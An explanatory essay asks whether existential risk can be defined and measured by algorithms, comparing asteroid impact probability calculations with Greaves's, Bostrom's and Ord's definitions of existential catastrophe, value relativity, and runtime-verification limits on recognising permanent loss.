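# Whether existential risk can be defined and measured by algorithms, and the idea of an epistemic existential filter

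## The question and the terms it needs

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of the value its future could have had. Researchers have estimated the probability of such a catastrophe and of possible causes, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. Astronomers publish similar figures for asteroids, but they can say exactly what it means for a known asteroid to hit Earth, and a program can compute the chance from the asteroid's orbit. Nobody has a procedure like that for the chance that humanity permanently loses its potential. The question is whether this is because nobody has done the work yet or because no program could ever do it.

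### How a program computes the chance of an impact

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) runs Sentry-II, a program that calculates the chance that each known near-Earth asteroid will hit Earth. JPL's *NASA's Next-Generation Asteroid Impact Monitoring System Goes Online* (2021) describes the procedure. Telescopes measure an asteroid's position in the sky, and software finds the orbit that best fits the measurements. Every measurement has a small error, so the true orbit may differ slightly from the best fit. The program therefore draws thousands of random orbits from the cloud of possible orbits around the best fit, calculates the path of a "virtual asteroid" on each one, and picks out those that could strike Earth.

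Roa, Farnocchia and Chesley (2021), in *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment*, wrote the probability as an integral:

$$P(F)=\int_D I_F(x)\,q(x)\,dx$$

Here *x* is a list of numbers that fixes an orbit, usually three for the asteroid's position and three for its velocity. The function *q*(*x*) gives the probability density of each orbit given the observations, a bell curve in six dimensions centred on the best fit. *D* is the region the program searches, which Roa and colleagues made so wide that the true orbit has less than an 8 in a billion chance of lying outside it. *F* is the set of orbits that strike Earth on a given date by a given path, and *I* equals 1 for an orbit in that set and 0 otherwise. The integral therefore adds up the probability of the orbits that hit. If 310 out of 10,000 randomly drawn orbits hit Earth, the estimate is 3.1%.

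Counting hits among sampled orbits is impractical when the chance of impact is tiny. At 3 in 10 million, a program would have to draw more than three million orbits to expect one hit. Sentry-II instead simulates 10,000 virtual asteroids a century ahead and selects those that pass Earth at less than a tenth of its distance from the Sun. It searches from these near misses for neighbouring orbits that do hit, then concentrates its sampling around those orbits.

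The estimated chance that 2024 YR4, an asteroid 40 to 90 metres wide, would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 rose and then collapsed as observations accumulated. According to the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025), it was 1.2% on 27 January 2025, 3.1% on 18 February and 0.004% on 23 February. NASA's *Dark Skies Bring New Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4, Lower Impact Probability* (2025) reported that the peak was the highest probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, and that one more night of observations cut it to 1.5%. This pattern is quite normal. As ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* explains, the probability rose because new measurements narrowed the range of possible orbits without ruling out an impact, so the orbits that hit Earth made up a larger share of those left. Further measurements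 narrowed the range until nearly all the remaining orbits missed Earth.

Other people can check these numbers. Three centres, at JPL, the European Space Agency and a service called NEODyS, calculated the risk from 2024 YR4. *NEOForCE* (2025) presents a separate program and compares its results with NASA's. For the asteroid 2008 JL3, the two probabilities of an impact in 2027 are 1.39 and 1.50 in 10,000. The programs differ more on less likely impacts. For 2000 SG344, an asteroid whose orbit closely resembles Earth's, NASA's Sentry-II lists 300 possible impacts and the newer program lists 1,363, but their counts of impacts more likely than one in a million are much closer, at 138 and 172.

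Agreement between programs is only moderately reassuring, since both could share a mistake about the physics. A better test is whether the asteroid appears where predicted. In February 2026 astronomers observed 2024 YR4 with the James Webb Space Telescope, when it was far too faint for any telescope on the ground. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the asteroid was half a standard deviation from its predicted position. The new data also ruled out a collision with the Moon, previously given a 4% chance, and any impact on Earth in the next hundred years. Astronomers can repeat this kind of test on other asteroids without waiting for a disaster, though one result does not validate every probability Sentry-II has produced.

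### A first pass at the definition

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which gave the field its central term, defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord later based the definition on potential alone. He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe. The blog post *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes both of Ord's definitions and gives his explanation that "humanity" is not meant to exclude other animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*.

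Both definitions cover more than extinction. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, also counts a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and an inescapable dystopia. Bostrom excluded a brutal worldwide regime that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from it. Both definitions depend on the permanence of the loss and on the idea of potential, meaning what humanity's future could still amount to. Neither permanence nor potential is an exact term, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, found several rival ways to make them exact.

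Bostrom also defined probability as the "best current subjective estimate" of the chance of the bad outcome. He gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, before which there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk at the time because people could not yet rule it out.

The asteroid figure and the existential one both express somebody's incomplete knowledge, so it seems wrong to call the first objective and the second subjective. In February 2025 the asteroid was already on its course, and the 3.1% described what astronomers knew about that course. The asteroid figure differs in where it comes from, and the integral makes this difference easy to see.

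The formula can still be written if *x* stands for a whole possible course of history, *q*(*x*) is the probability of that history given everything we know today, and *I* equals 1 if humanity permanently loses its potential in it. But nobody knows how to evaluate it. Six numbers and the law of gravity determine an asteroid's path well enough for this purpose, while no short list of measurements and no known law determines the course of a civilisation. The spread of *q* for an asteroid comes from telescope errors, which astronomers have measured many times, but there is no such record for histories. Bostrom noted that smaller impacts help to quantify the chance of a species-destroying one, but that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent.

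To assign *I* a value of 1 or 0 for a given history, one has to say what would have made the future valuable and whether its loss is permanent. An asteroid impact is easier to define. The asteroid hits if its path comes closer to Earth's centre than Earth's own radius, with a margin for the atmosphere, and whether it does so is settled on a particular day. The problem of defining *I* would still arise for an asteroid much larger than 2024 YR4. Sentry-II could compute the chance that it strikes, but its orbit can't determine whether the survivors would rebuild a civilisation.

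### Algorithms and questions they cannot decide

An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions that a machine can carry out without further judgement. This is close to what logicians call an effective method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* also describes as having a finite number of exact instructions. Long division is an algorithm, but "divide the money fairly" is not one until somebody defines "fairly" in terms a machine can apply.

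A specification of existential catastrophe would define it exactly enough for a program to use. A classifier would be the program that applies this specification to a description of a possible future and outputs "catastrophe" or "not catastrophe". Sentry-II contains both for impacts. The specification is the condition on the distance from Earth's centre, and the classifier is the part of the program that assigns each orbit a 1 or a 0.

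An exact specification does not guarantee a working classifier, because some exact yes-or-no questions are undecidable. A question is decidable if some algorithm stops with the right answer on every input.

The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, from the text of a program and an input for it, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose somebody had an algorithm H that always answered correctly. They could then build a program D that takes the text of any program *p* and uses H to find out whether *p* stops when given its own text as input. D loops for ever if H's answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D runs on its own text, it therefore loops for ever if H's answer is that it stops, and stops if H's answer is that it runs for ever. H is wrong in either case, so no such algorithm exists.

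This proof shows that no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. Programmers can still prove that a particular program halts, and they routinely do. The question also becomes decidable when it has a time limit. To find out whether a program stops within a million steps, one can run it for a million steps. A definition of catastrophe that depends on the word "permanently" has no time limit, which is at least a reason to suspect a similar problem.

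### What it would take to measure existential risk by algorithm

The claim that existential risk "cannot be measured by algorithms" runs together several claims, and an argument for one of them may do nothing for the others. It helps to ask:

1. Can a program state what the catastrophe is?
2. Can it assign the catastrophe a probability?
3. Can anyone check that this probability is reliable?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. "No human being is alive on 1 January 2100" is a very exact criterion, and a program could apply it to any sufficiently detailed account of the future, but it does not provide a probability. Anyone can invent a probability, and a program can print one. It is harder to show that the number deserves more trust than another ten times larger. Bostrom remarked that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since there would be no chance of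 collecting the winnings. For the same reason, nobody could compare a forecast with the outcome after an extinction. Survival is weak evidence about the size of the risk, because we should expect a century without catastrophe whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

The word "algorithmic" can refer to a fixed formal procedure that people wrote down in full, such as the test for an impact, or to a model trained on data. In training, people supply examples and an automatic process adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples. The trained model is still an algorithm in the strict sense, because a machine runs it by following exact instructions. A proof that a question is undecidable therefore applies to it too. Such a proof rules out a method that always stops and is always right, but a model that is usually right remains possible.

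If nobody can specify exactly what counts as an existential catastrophe, a formal procedure has nothing to work with, but a trained model may not need a specification. No programmer can write an exact rule for what a cat looks like in a photograph, yet trained models recognise cats very well. Those models learned from a great many pictures of cats, however, and history holds no example of an existential catastrophe. A model could instead learn from people's judgments of imagined futures, but it would at best reproduce those judgments, including any mistakes in them. Where people disagree, somebody would still have to choose whose judgments to use.

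A limit on algorithms would bear on the choice between people and machines only if people escape it. Nobody has shown that a human being can settle the halting problem for every program, although a few thinkers, including the physicist Roger Penrose, have argued that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer does. Missing historical records are also unavailable to a panel of experts. Greaves imagines an evaluator just after a totalitarian takeover of the whole world, who could not know with certainty that the takeover was permanent. Her example applies equally to a person and a program.

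People may have a better claim than machines to decide what a good future would be, but that seems to be more a matter of authority than of skill at calculation. Someone can believe that humanity should choose its own values and also that a machine would estimate the odds at least as well as people do.

In the 2024 preprint *Epistemic Doom In The Deepfake Era*, Nadisha-Marie Aliman connects doubts about what algorithms can do with the idea of a filter, a step at which civilisations may fail. She asks whether humanity could bring about an "epistemic existential filter" by overrating algorithms and underrating its own power to create knowledge.

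## Definitions of existential catastrophe and what a program would need to apply them

Sentry-II can sort orbits into hits and misses because its programmers had an exact definition of a hit. A classifier for existential catastrophes would need an equally exact definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves divides the definitions she surveys into four types, which treat an existential catastrophe as premature extinction, a loss of value, a loss of expected value or a loss of potential.

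### Extinction

The simplest definition would be human extinction. Greaves rejects it for two reasons. First, humanity will die out eventually whatever we do, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so extinction is catastrophic only if it comes early. Second, the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a loss if our descendants evolve into another species, or if equally intelligent and sentient beings replace us. Her improved definition is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. If Earth became uninhabitable, people living on other planets would count as survivors under this definition, but unrelated aliens would not.

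The improved definition is harder for a program to apply than the crude one. Checking whether any member of *Homo sapiens* is alive takes little judgement. But nobody has a test for whether our successors are sentient, and deciding what counts as "premature" requires a view on how long humanity could have lasted.

Defining existential catastrophe as extinction also leaves out much of what worries people who study these risks. Greaves lists three scenarios in which humans survive: a nuclear war or pandemic that permanently reduces the survivors to subsistence, a totalitarian regime that keeps most future people in misery, and climate change so extreme that Earth can permanently support far fewer people.

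Some people doubt that extinction would be so terrible. It plainly would be if the goodness of the world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, because extinction removes an enormous number of lives from the sum. This is less clear if all that matters is whether particular people are made better or worse off, since people who are never born don't suffer from extinction. Others give far more weight to suffering than to happiness, or think that humans do so much harm to animals that human extinction would be an improvement. Many of these people would still regard a permanent worldwide dictatorship as a catastrophe. For simplicity, Greaves assumes that early extinction would be enormously bad and defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as early extinction, or worse.

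### Actual value and expected value

If the benchmark is applied to what actually happens, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This is convenient for a programmer because the loss is a difference in value, which doesn't depend on where the zero is set.

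However, the definition also picks out some events that nobody would call catastrophes. Suppose you help someone across the road, the small delay changes which people are later born, and a century later this leads to a permanent dictatorship. Helping the pedestrian then counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks this is strange but perhaps acceptable, because nobody could have foreseen it and refusing to help might just as easily have ended in disaster. Counting only the harm contained in the event itself would exclude such cases, but it would also exclude extinction, since most of the loss from extinction lies in the centuries afterwards.

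Greaves prefers to define the loss by what one could have expected. The expected value of the future is the average value of all the ways it could go, weighted by their probabilities. If *C* is the event in question, the condition is

$$E[V,p]-E[V,p(\cdot\mid C)]>\alpha\,\big(E[V,p]-E[V,p(\cdot\mid X)]\big)$$

The left side is the loss in expected value if *C* happens. The bracket on the right is the loss if humanity immediately went extinct. *C* is an existential catastrophe if the first loss is larger than a fraction α of the second.

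To evaluate this, a program needs four inputs:

- a value function *V*, which gives every possible future a number for how good it is;
- a probability distribution *p* over those futures, which depends on whose evidence we use and at what time;
- the extinction baseline *X*, that is, immediate and painless extinction;
- the threshold α, a fraction below 1.

Greaves says that α is somewhat arbitrary and that 90% and 50% would both be reasonable. She does not regard this as a defect, because the ordinary concept is just as vague.

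The benchmark can fail badly for an evaluator who does not think extinction is bad. Suppose the evaluator expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness and values it at −10, with extinction at 0. With α at 0.9, the right side of the formula is −9. An event that changes nothing has a loss of 0, which exceeds −9, so the program would report it as an existential catastrophe. Extinction has a loss of −10, which does not exceed −9, so the program would not report it. Greaves acknowledges that people who don't think extinction is bad would need a different benchmark. A programmer would have to find one before letting such people enter their values.

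### A dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape

The inputs matter a great deal in a case Greaves calls Dictatorship with Narrow Escape Hatch, in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world. The regime's structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it.

Greaves does not put values on these outcomes, so the following ones are only an illustration. The future is worth 100 before the takeover and extinction is worth 0. A future under the dictatorship is worth 5, and if people escape, the future is worth 100 again. The expected value after the takeover is

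$$0.01\times 100+0.99\times 5=5.95$$

The takeover therefore costs 94.05. That exceeds the 90 required when α is 0.9, so it is an existential catastrophe. It falls short of the 95 required when α is 0.95. The answer also changes if the evaluator thinks better of life under the regime:

| Value of a future under the dictatorship | Expected value after the takeover | Loss | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.95 |
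|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.95 | 94.05 | existential | existential | not existential |
| 15 | 15.85 | 84.15 | existential | not existential | not existential |
| 60 | 60.40 | 39.60 | not existential | not existential | not existential |

A program would always do this arithmetic correctly, but two careful people could still get different answers from it by entering different values. If both set α at 0.9, but one values the dictatorship at 5 and the other at 15, only the first will classify it as an existential catastrophe. Even with the dictatorship at 5 and α at 0.9, it stops qualifying once the chance of escape rises above about 5.3%. If α is 0.95 instead, it doesn't qualify whatever the chance of escape, because even an inescapable dictatorship would mean a loss of exactly 95, and the formula requires more than that.

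Bostrom and Ord define an existential catastrophe as a loss of potential, so applying their definition requires specifying what "potential" means. Ord has considered reading it as the value of the best future that remains possible. In the escape hatch case, this value is 100 both before and after the takeover, since people may still overthrow the regime. On this reading, humanity would have lost no potential, which Greaves takes to be the wrong answer.

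A more general problem with this reading is that physics almost never rules out a future completely. Greaves points out that even after an extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom for atom. A program that measured potential by the best remaining possibility would therefore return roughly the same number before and after every disaster. We could tell it to ignore extremely unlikely futures, but then we would have to choose a probability threshold, and the definition would again depend on probabilities.

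Ord has also considered defining potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves objects that many feared scenarios are catastrophes because humanity would not act well in them. People living under a permanent dictatorship, for example, could not choose the best policy for the species. She concludes that "potential", properly understood, means expected value.

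If people escape from the dictatorship, the expected value of the future rises from 5.95 back to 100. Greaves calls this an "existential eucatastrophe", a term from Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. Even if the regime falls a year later, the takeover remains an existential catastrophe under the definition based on expected value, whereas under the one based on actual value it would turn out never to have been one.

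### Bad news and bad events

Greaves uses a hypothetical calculation to define what it means for an event to "bring about" a loss of expected value. She starts from the probabilities people have now, supposes that the event happens, and works out new probabilities from there. She doesn't rely on how people's beliefs actually change after the event, because extinction would leave nobody to change their beliefs. People might also discover that a dictatorship is permanent only years after the damage was done, and their beliefs would change only then.

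One way to do this is conditioning, which keeps only the possible histories in which the event happens and scales up their probabilities until they add to 1. The other is counterfactual imaging, which takes each history in which the event does not happen and moves its probability to the histories that would have followed if it had happened. The two can give very different results. A low barometer reading is good evidence of a storm, so conditioning on it raises the probability of a storm, but imaging on it does not, because pushing the needle down would not change the weather.

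In Greaves's example, Secret Lock-in, a dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim, but a resistance forms and people hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Only the rulers' inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime permanent. Let *D* be the event that humanity finds this out. It seems natural to say that the takeover was the catastrophe and that *D* is merely very bad news.

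We can reuse the numbers from the escape hatch case. Suppose that before *D*, people think there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, and that the evidence found in *D* would raise that chance to 99%. The future is worth 5 if the regime is permanent and 100 if it isn't, so its expected value before *D* is 90.5. If we condition on *D*, the expected value falls to 5.95. The loss is 84.55, which is more than 90% of 90.5, so *D* itself counts as an existential catastrophe.

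If we use imaging instead, the chance that the regime is permanent stays at 10%, because finding evidence of a lock-in does not cause one. Most of the probability ends up on histories in which people find convincing but misleading evidence. Expected value stays at 90.5, so *D* does not reduce it.

Greaves prefers imaging for this reason, though she admits that the argument isn't conclusive. Someone could accept that *D* is a catastrophe without acting foolishly. Refusing to investigate the regime would lower the chance of discovering that it is permanent, and equally the chance of discovering that it can fall.

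A program that uses conditioning needs only a table with the probability of every combination of events. A program that uses imaging also needs a causal model to determine what would have happened if things had gone differently. Two programs using imaging could therefore have the same table and still give different results because their causal models differ.

Both methods can miss catastrophes that have already happened. Suppose a permanent dictatorship began in 2010, everyone has known this since, and somebody runs the program in 2023. The 2023 probabilities already reflect the takeover, so assuming that it happened doesn't change them, and the program finds no loss and reports no catastrophe. Greaves suggests that whether an event is an existential catastrophe may depend on the time from which one judges it. If so, the program should use the probabilities from just before the takeover,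 which would require a record of what people had reason to believe then.

The program could instead use objective chances, which don't depend on anybody's evidence. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even, and we can read this as a claim about the political situation rather than his state of mind. The program would compare the chances before and after an event, and in Secret Lock-in it would correctly identify the takeover as the catastrophe. But such chances depend on a theory of how the world works, and it is unclear whether the right theory comes from biology, psychology or social science. Greaves leans towards evidence-based probabilities because they avoid this complication. The proper source of any such probability is also disputed.

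### Permanence and the state of the world

The formula doesn't require the loss to be permanent. Greaves uses a deliberately unrealistic case to show why one might want to add this requirement. In the 21st century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people who live in constant torment, more than the total number of people expected to live after 2200. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and by 2200 life is back to normal. This could reduce expected value as much as extinction would, yet humanity's future after 2200 is as good as it ever was. Greaves's preferred definition keeps the condition on expected value but excludes this case by requiring the loss to be permanent. It bases probabilities on evidence and uses imaging to determine what an event brings about.

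She also explains that a loss is "permanent" if, for every later date, a large fraction of the expected value of the future from that date onwards is gone. The sadist's crime fails this test for every date after 2200. If there were no last date, a program that checked the dates one by one would never finish, so it would need some other way to recognise a permanent loss.

Could we avoid all the trouble over values by describing catastrophes in plain factual terms? Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, come close to doing this in an analysis of how advanced AI might lead to disaster. They describe the state of the world along three dimensions, which are biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency, and each has a corresponding endpoint:

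- extinction, when no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive;
- irreversible collapse, when people survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation;
- permanent disempowerment, when humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and any realistic way to regain it, perhaps while living in comfort.

Any one of these is enough for an existential catastrophe, and they can overlap. Separating them shows how much an argument has to establish. Evidence that a disaster could wreck the world economy is not evidence that civilisation would never recover, and a collapse of civilisation would still leave survivors scattered around the planet.

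But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a description of a state cannot show by itself that a loss is irreversible. Suppose two societies have the same population, ruined industry and weak institutions, but one has kept the knowledge and organisation it needs to rebuild and the other has lost them for good. They may look identical on all three dimensions today and have completely different futures. A classifier that reads a snapshot of the world will therefore miss the difference unless the snapshot includes what people could still do. The three summary measures don't contain that information, though a complete physical description might in principle.

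A comment on the LessWrong post *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* describes a hypothetical reasoner that can perfectly simulate the position of every atom in some future year. It still couldn't tell whether that arrangement of atoms is "doom" unless somebody had told it what the word covers.

Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish an outcome from an estimate of its probability, so a low chance of recovery does not make a collapse irreversible. In the escape hatch case, Greaves would call the takeover an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, because of what people can expect from then on. For Sienicki and Sienicki, the disempowerment is permanent only if there is no realistic means of restoration. "Realistic" is a threshold here, much like α, and it is hard to say whether a 1% chance meets it.

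This approach also depends on values. Sienicki and Sienicki propose no numerical threshold for collapse. They represent agency by a number between 0 and 1, but they say the scale is uncalibrated and leaves open how influence is shared among people, so a world in which a thousand people control everything could score high or low. They accept that calling a loss of agency existential involves judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Greaves makes the same point about descriptive definitions in general. People choose a factual description because they believe it picks out the worst outcomes, and somebody with other beliefs would choose another. Once the description is fixed, a program can apply it without any reference to values, even though people relied on their values to choose it.

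### The argument that the concept is relative

Near the end of her preprint, Aliman calls "algorithmic, necessarily relative 'existential risk'" a non-obvious term. She does not explain what the risk is relative to, and she describes the paper as an art project written for her own education. She is unlikely to mean that relativity makes the concept useless, because she presents overrating algorithms as an understudied existential risk.

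Her source for the remark about the term is Varshney (2023), *Decolonial AI Alignment*, which discusses how companies train language models to follow certain values. Varshney argues that when a company treats its own Western ethics as universally correct and gives communities no way to change them, it repeats the colonial pattern of the powerful replacing other people's morality with their own. He asks to whom a model is supposed to be "harmless", a value that sounds impossible to oppose.

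Aliman does not explain how this extends to existential risk, but the argument might be that if companies should not decide for everybody what "harmless" means, perhaps researchers should not decide for everybody what "potential" means. However, Varshney's own position is less relativist than this use of it suggests. He draws on a distinction in Hindu thought between *sādhāraṇa-dharma*, the goods common to everyone, and *viśeṣa-dharma*, the duties that depend on a person's situation. Avoiding harm to living beings is among the common goods, though a soldier may kill enemy soldiers in battle. The death of every human being would presumably violate *sādhāraṇa-dharma*.

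The case against a single definition is much more developed in work on existential risk itself. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp listed accommodating different values and crafting precise definitions among the field's general challenges. In a later version (2024), they argue that the field's most influential definitions depend on three uncommon beliefs: that it would be valuable for humans to become something beyond human, that we should maximise total well-being, and that the far future can matter more than the present. They mention a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes the second belief. They concede that an unpopular view may be right, but argue that relying on one is risky when nobody knows which morality is correct.

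If humanity lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years without major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, as Cremer and Kemp interpret it, in the same category as dying out soon in a nuclear war. The figures they cite help explain this view. One estimate puts the number of future people at $10^{16}$ if humanity stays on Earth, and another puts the number of happy simulated minds at $10^{58}$ if it spreads through space. If every life counts equally and the larger future has a one-in-a-million chance, the expected number of lives is about $10^{52}$, and an event that permanently confines humanity to Earth eliminates almost all of them. Someone who cares about how well or how justly people live, rather than how many there are, may see no loss at all, and the formula works equally well with that value function.

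Cremer and Kemp also argue that Ord's plan for dealing with this is circular. Ord proposes that humanity should first reduce existential risk to a low level and then take its time to work out what its potential is, in what he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp ask how we would know that we had reduced threats to our potential if we hadn't yet decided what it was. They acknowledge that some outcomes, such as extinction or a nuclear winter, would ruin almost anyone's plans, but they expect much more disagreement about others. People who hope to overcome the limits of human biology may see slower technological progress as a threat, while others feel threatened by faster progress.

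*Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for setting the threshold for existential catastrophe so high that genocide falls below it. Bostrom classified the annihilation of a people as a "local terminal risk" and wrote that even the worst disasters of the past were "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. The chapter presents this view as callous and colonial. It also cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who argues that Indigenous peoples have already lived through many of the hardships that others now dread, including ecosystem collapse and forced relocation.

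Bostrom's classification does not imply that genocide is unimportant, and a term for threats to everyone is useful. But the criticism identifies another input, the group whose future is measured. The formula measures the loss of humanity's future. If we substitute a particular people, its annihilation is a total loss by the same calculation. The chapter also contends that those who commit genocide try to remove some ways of being human from the Earth permanently. A value function that treats each people as irreplaceable would count such a removal as a permanent loss for humanity too, though whether the loss exceeded α would depend on the numbers.

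### Why relativity does not stop a program

All these critics are right that the concept depends on values, at least when it covers more than extinction, but that doesn't mean a program can't apply it.

Extinction is the easiest case because whether anyone is alive does not depend on moral views. Cremer and Kemp agree that extinction lends itself to scientific study, and they recommend studying its likelihood separately from the ethics of how bad it would be. This would also prevent a common mistake by journalists, who have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction. The separation works best for the crude definition of extinction, under which every *Homo sapiens* is dead. Under Greaves's improved definition, a program would have to decide whether a machine civilisation counts as our successor, which depends on both the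 science of sentience and a view about what matters.

For the wider concept, Greaves accepts that the label is relative to an evaluator. You and I may have different evidence, so an event can be an existential catastrophe relative to my probabilities but not yours. She does not settle who the evaluator should be, but suggests that it could be the speaker or perhaps humanity as a whole. A program can still apply the definition, because it can take *V* and α from the user and determine whether the takeover is existential by that user's standards.

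A program could also run the same case with many different values and report how far the answers agree. Cremer and Kemp ask the field to distinguish risks that look threatening across a broad range of values from those that look threatening only under one idea of potential, and a program would be rather good at this. It would find that early extinction counts as a catastrophe under nearly every value function on which the future is worth having, but that a billion quiet years on Earth counts as one under only some of them.

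A more difficult objection is that some people's values may not fit into a function. *V* has to assign a number to every possible future, and the numbers have to be consistent. Varshney describes a moral tradition that teaches mainly through stories. People in it reason from a situation in an epic to a similar one in their own lives, and one person may comfortably hold contradictory views. He argues that current training methods exclude such knowledge because they start from explicit instructions. A formal value function would exclude it for the same reason. A trained model might do better, since it could learn from stories and from people's reactions to them. But it would still have to give one answer about the takeover, and where the stories conflict, its training would determine which answer it gives.

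### Who would set the values

Greaves's formula takes a single value function, whoever the evaluator is. A government or an international body that wanted an official classifier would have to combine the values of many people, and the classification could depend on how it combined them.

Suppose three people judge the dictatorship with the escape hatch, and α is 0.9. Two of them value a future under the regime at 5 and the third values it at 30. If they vote on whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe, the result is yes by two to one. If they average their values first, the dictatorship is worth 13.3, the loss is 85.8, and the takeover is not an existential catastrophe. Their individual values are the same in both cases, so someone has to pick the method, and it would be hard to justify that choice without appealing to values again.

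Philosophers have proposed weighting moral theories by how likely they are to be true. Cremer and Kemp observe that under these proposals, total utilitarianism tends to dominate the result once one assumes a very large future population. Suppose the future is worth $10^{58}$ under one theory and $10^{16}$ under another. Even with only a 1% chance of being right, the first theory contributes $10^{56}$ to the average, far more than the second could. This assumes that the two theories measure value in the same units, and Cremer and Kemp question whether such comparisons make sense.

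They would rather have wider public deliberation and better evidence about what people around the world want from the far future. They suggest that it may be easier to agree first on dystopias that almost every moral view rejects than on an ideal. That seems sensible, and it would give a program a list of outcomes to work with. But the agreement would leave out the people with the most at stake, because on Greaves's definition most of the loss usually falls in the distant future, and nobody can ask the people who would live then what they want. It also wouldn't remove conflicts between people alive today. Varshney wants the communities that use a language model to set its values, which different communities can do by running differently tuned models side by side, but they can't each have their own worldwide policy on which risks to take.

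A committee of philosophers would face the same choices about value, threshold and method as a program's designers. A program with an explicit value function has the advantage that critics can read the values it uses. Similarly, Cremer and Kemp find it easier to challenge Bostrom, who states his commitments openly, than to challenge abstract definitions that seem neutral but contain unnoticed moral assumptions.

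A trained classifier would lose much of that advantage, because its values would be spread across a very large set of numbers that nobody wrote. Those values would come from whoever judged the training examples or instructed the judges. According to Varshney, the firms that supply human feedback for language models force their workers to apply the AI company's values instead of the workers' own, and withholding pay is the mildest of their methods. A catastrophe classifier trained this way would reproduce the company's idea of a catastrophe, even if the judges came from all over the world.

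## Whether a program can recognise a permanent loss

Greaves calls a loss permanent if it persists at every later date, and there may be no last date to check. The February 2026 LessWrong post *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* gives one mathematical argument based on this difficulty and another about evidence. The post concludes that any program for recognising permanent loss must misjudge some futures, and that a more accurate program needs information no computation can supply. Both conclusions are more or less correct as mathematics, but they matter much less for existential risk than the post suggests, because the unavoidable errors can be extremely small and the proofs assume a world that never ends.

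### Why every classifier misjudges some future

Suppose a simulation produces one digit for each year of a civilisation's future, 0 if the civilisation is in ruins that year and 1 if it is doing well. The loss is permanent if the digits are eventually all 0:

$$\exists T\ \ \forall t>T:\ x_t=0$$

In words, there is a year *T* such that every later year *t* is a year of ruin. Whether this is true depends only on the infinite tail of the sequence, so changing the first million digits would make no difference.

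A classifier can read any number of digits, but it must eventually stop and answer. One possible input is the history in which the civilisation is in ruins from the first year and never recovers.

1. The classifier stops after some finite number of zeros, say *n*, and answers.
2. If the answer is "not catastrophe", it is wrong, because this civilisation never recovers.
3. If the answer is "catastrophe", write a second history in which the civilisation is in ruins for *n* years, recovers in the next year and does well for ever after.
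4. Give the classifier this second history. The first *n* digits are the same as before, so it stops at the same place and again answers "catastrophe", which is now wrong.

A program that classifies a loss as permanent after 500 years of ruin will be wrong about a civilisation that recovers in year 501. Extending the period to 5,000 years leaves the same problem, because a civilisation could recover in year 5,001. A program that waits until recovery has been ruled out will never give an answer if the loss is in fact permanent.

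The result is not new. Computer scientists who work on runtime verification, which means checking a system's behaviour while it runs, have long sorted properties by what a finite record can establish. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) gives the basic asymmetry: a finite record can show that something bad has happened, but in general it can't show that nothing bad ever will. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, classifies a number of such properties, and three of them translate directly into claims about a civilisation:

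| Claim | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The civilisation is never in ruins | no | yes |
| The civilisation does well in at least one year | yes | no |
| From some year on, the civilisation is always in ruins | no | no |

Bollig's monitors can output "true", "false" or "?". If history could continue in any way, a monitor for permanent loss outputs "?" for ever. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) calls a record "ugly" if no continuation of it can lead to a verdict of "true" or "false", and for permanent loss every record is ugly. Allowing a program to output "?" prevents mistakes here, but only because the program never reaches either verdict.

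### How large the error has to be

A classifier that is wrong about one bizarre future might still be excellent, so the post tries to measure the error. It uses the Solomonoff prior, which gives more probability to histories that a short program can generate. The prior can be pictured as a universal computer, which can run any program, running one written by coin flips. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (Barmpalias, 2017) describes how this gives every finite output a probability. The coin flips produce a particular *k*-bit program with probability $2^{-k}$, so an output whose shortest program has *k* bits has a probability of roughly $2^{-k}$.

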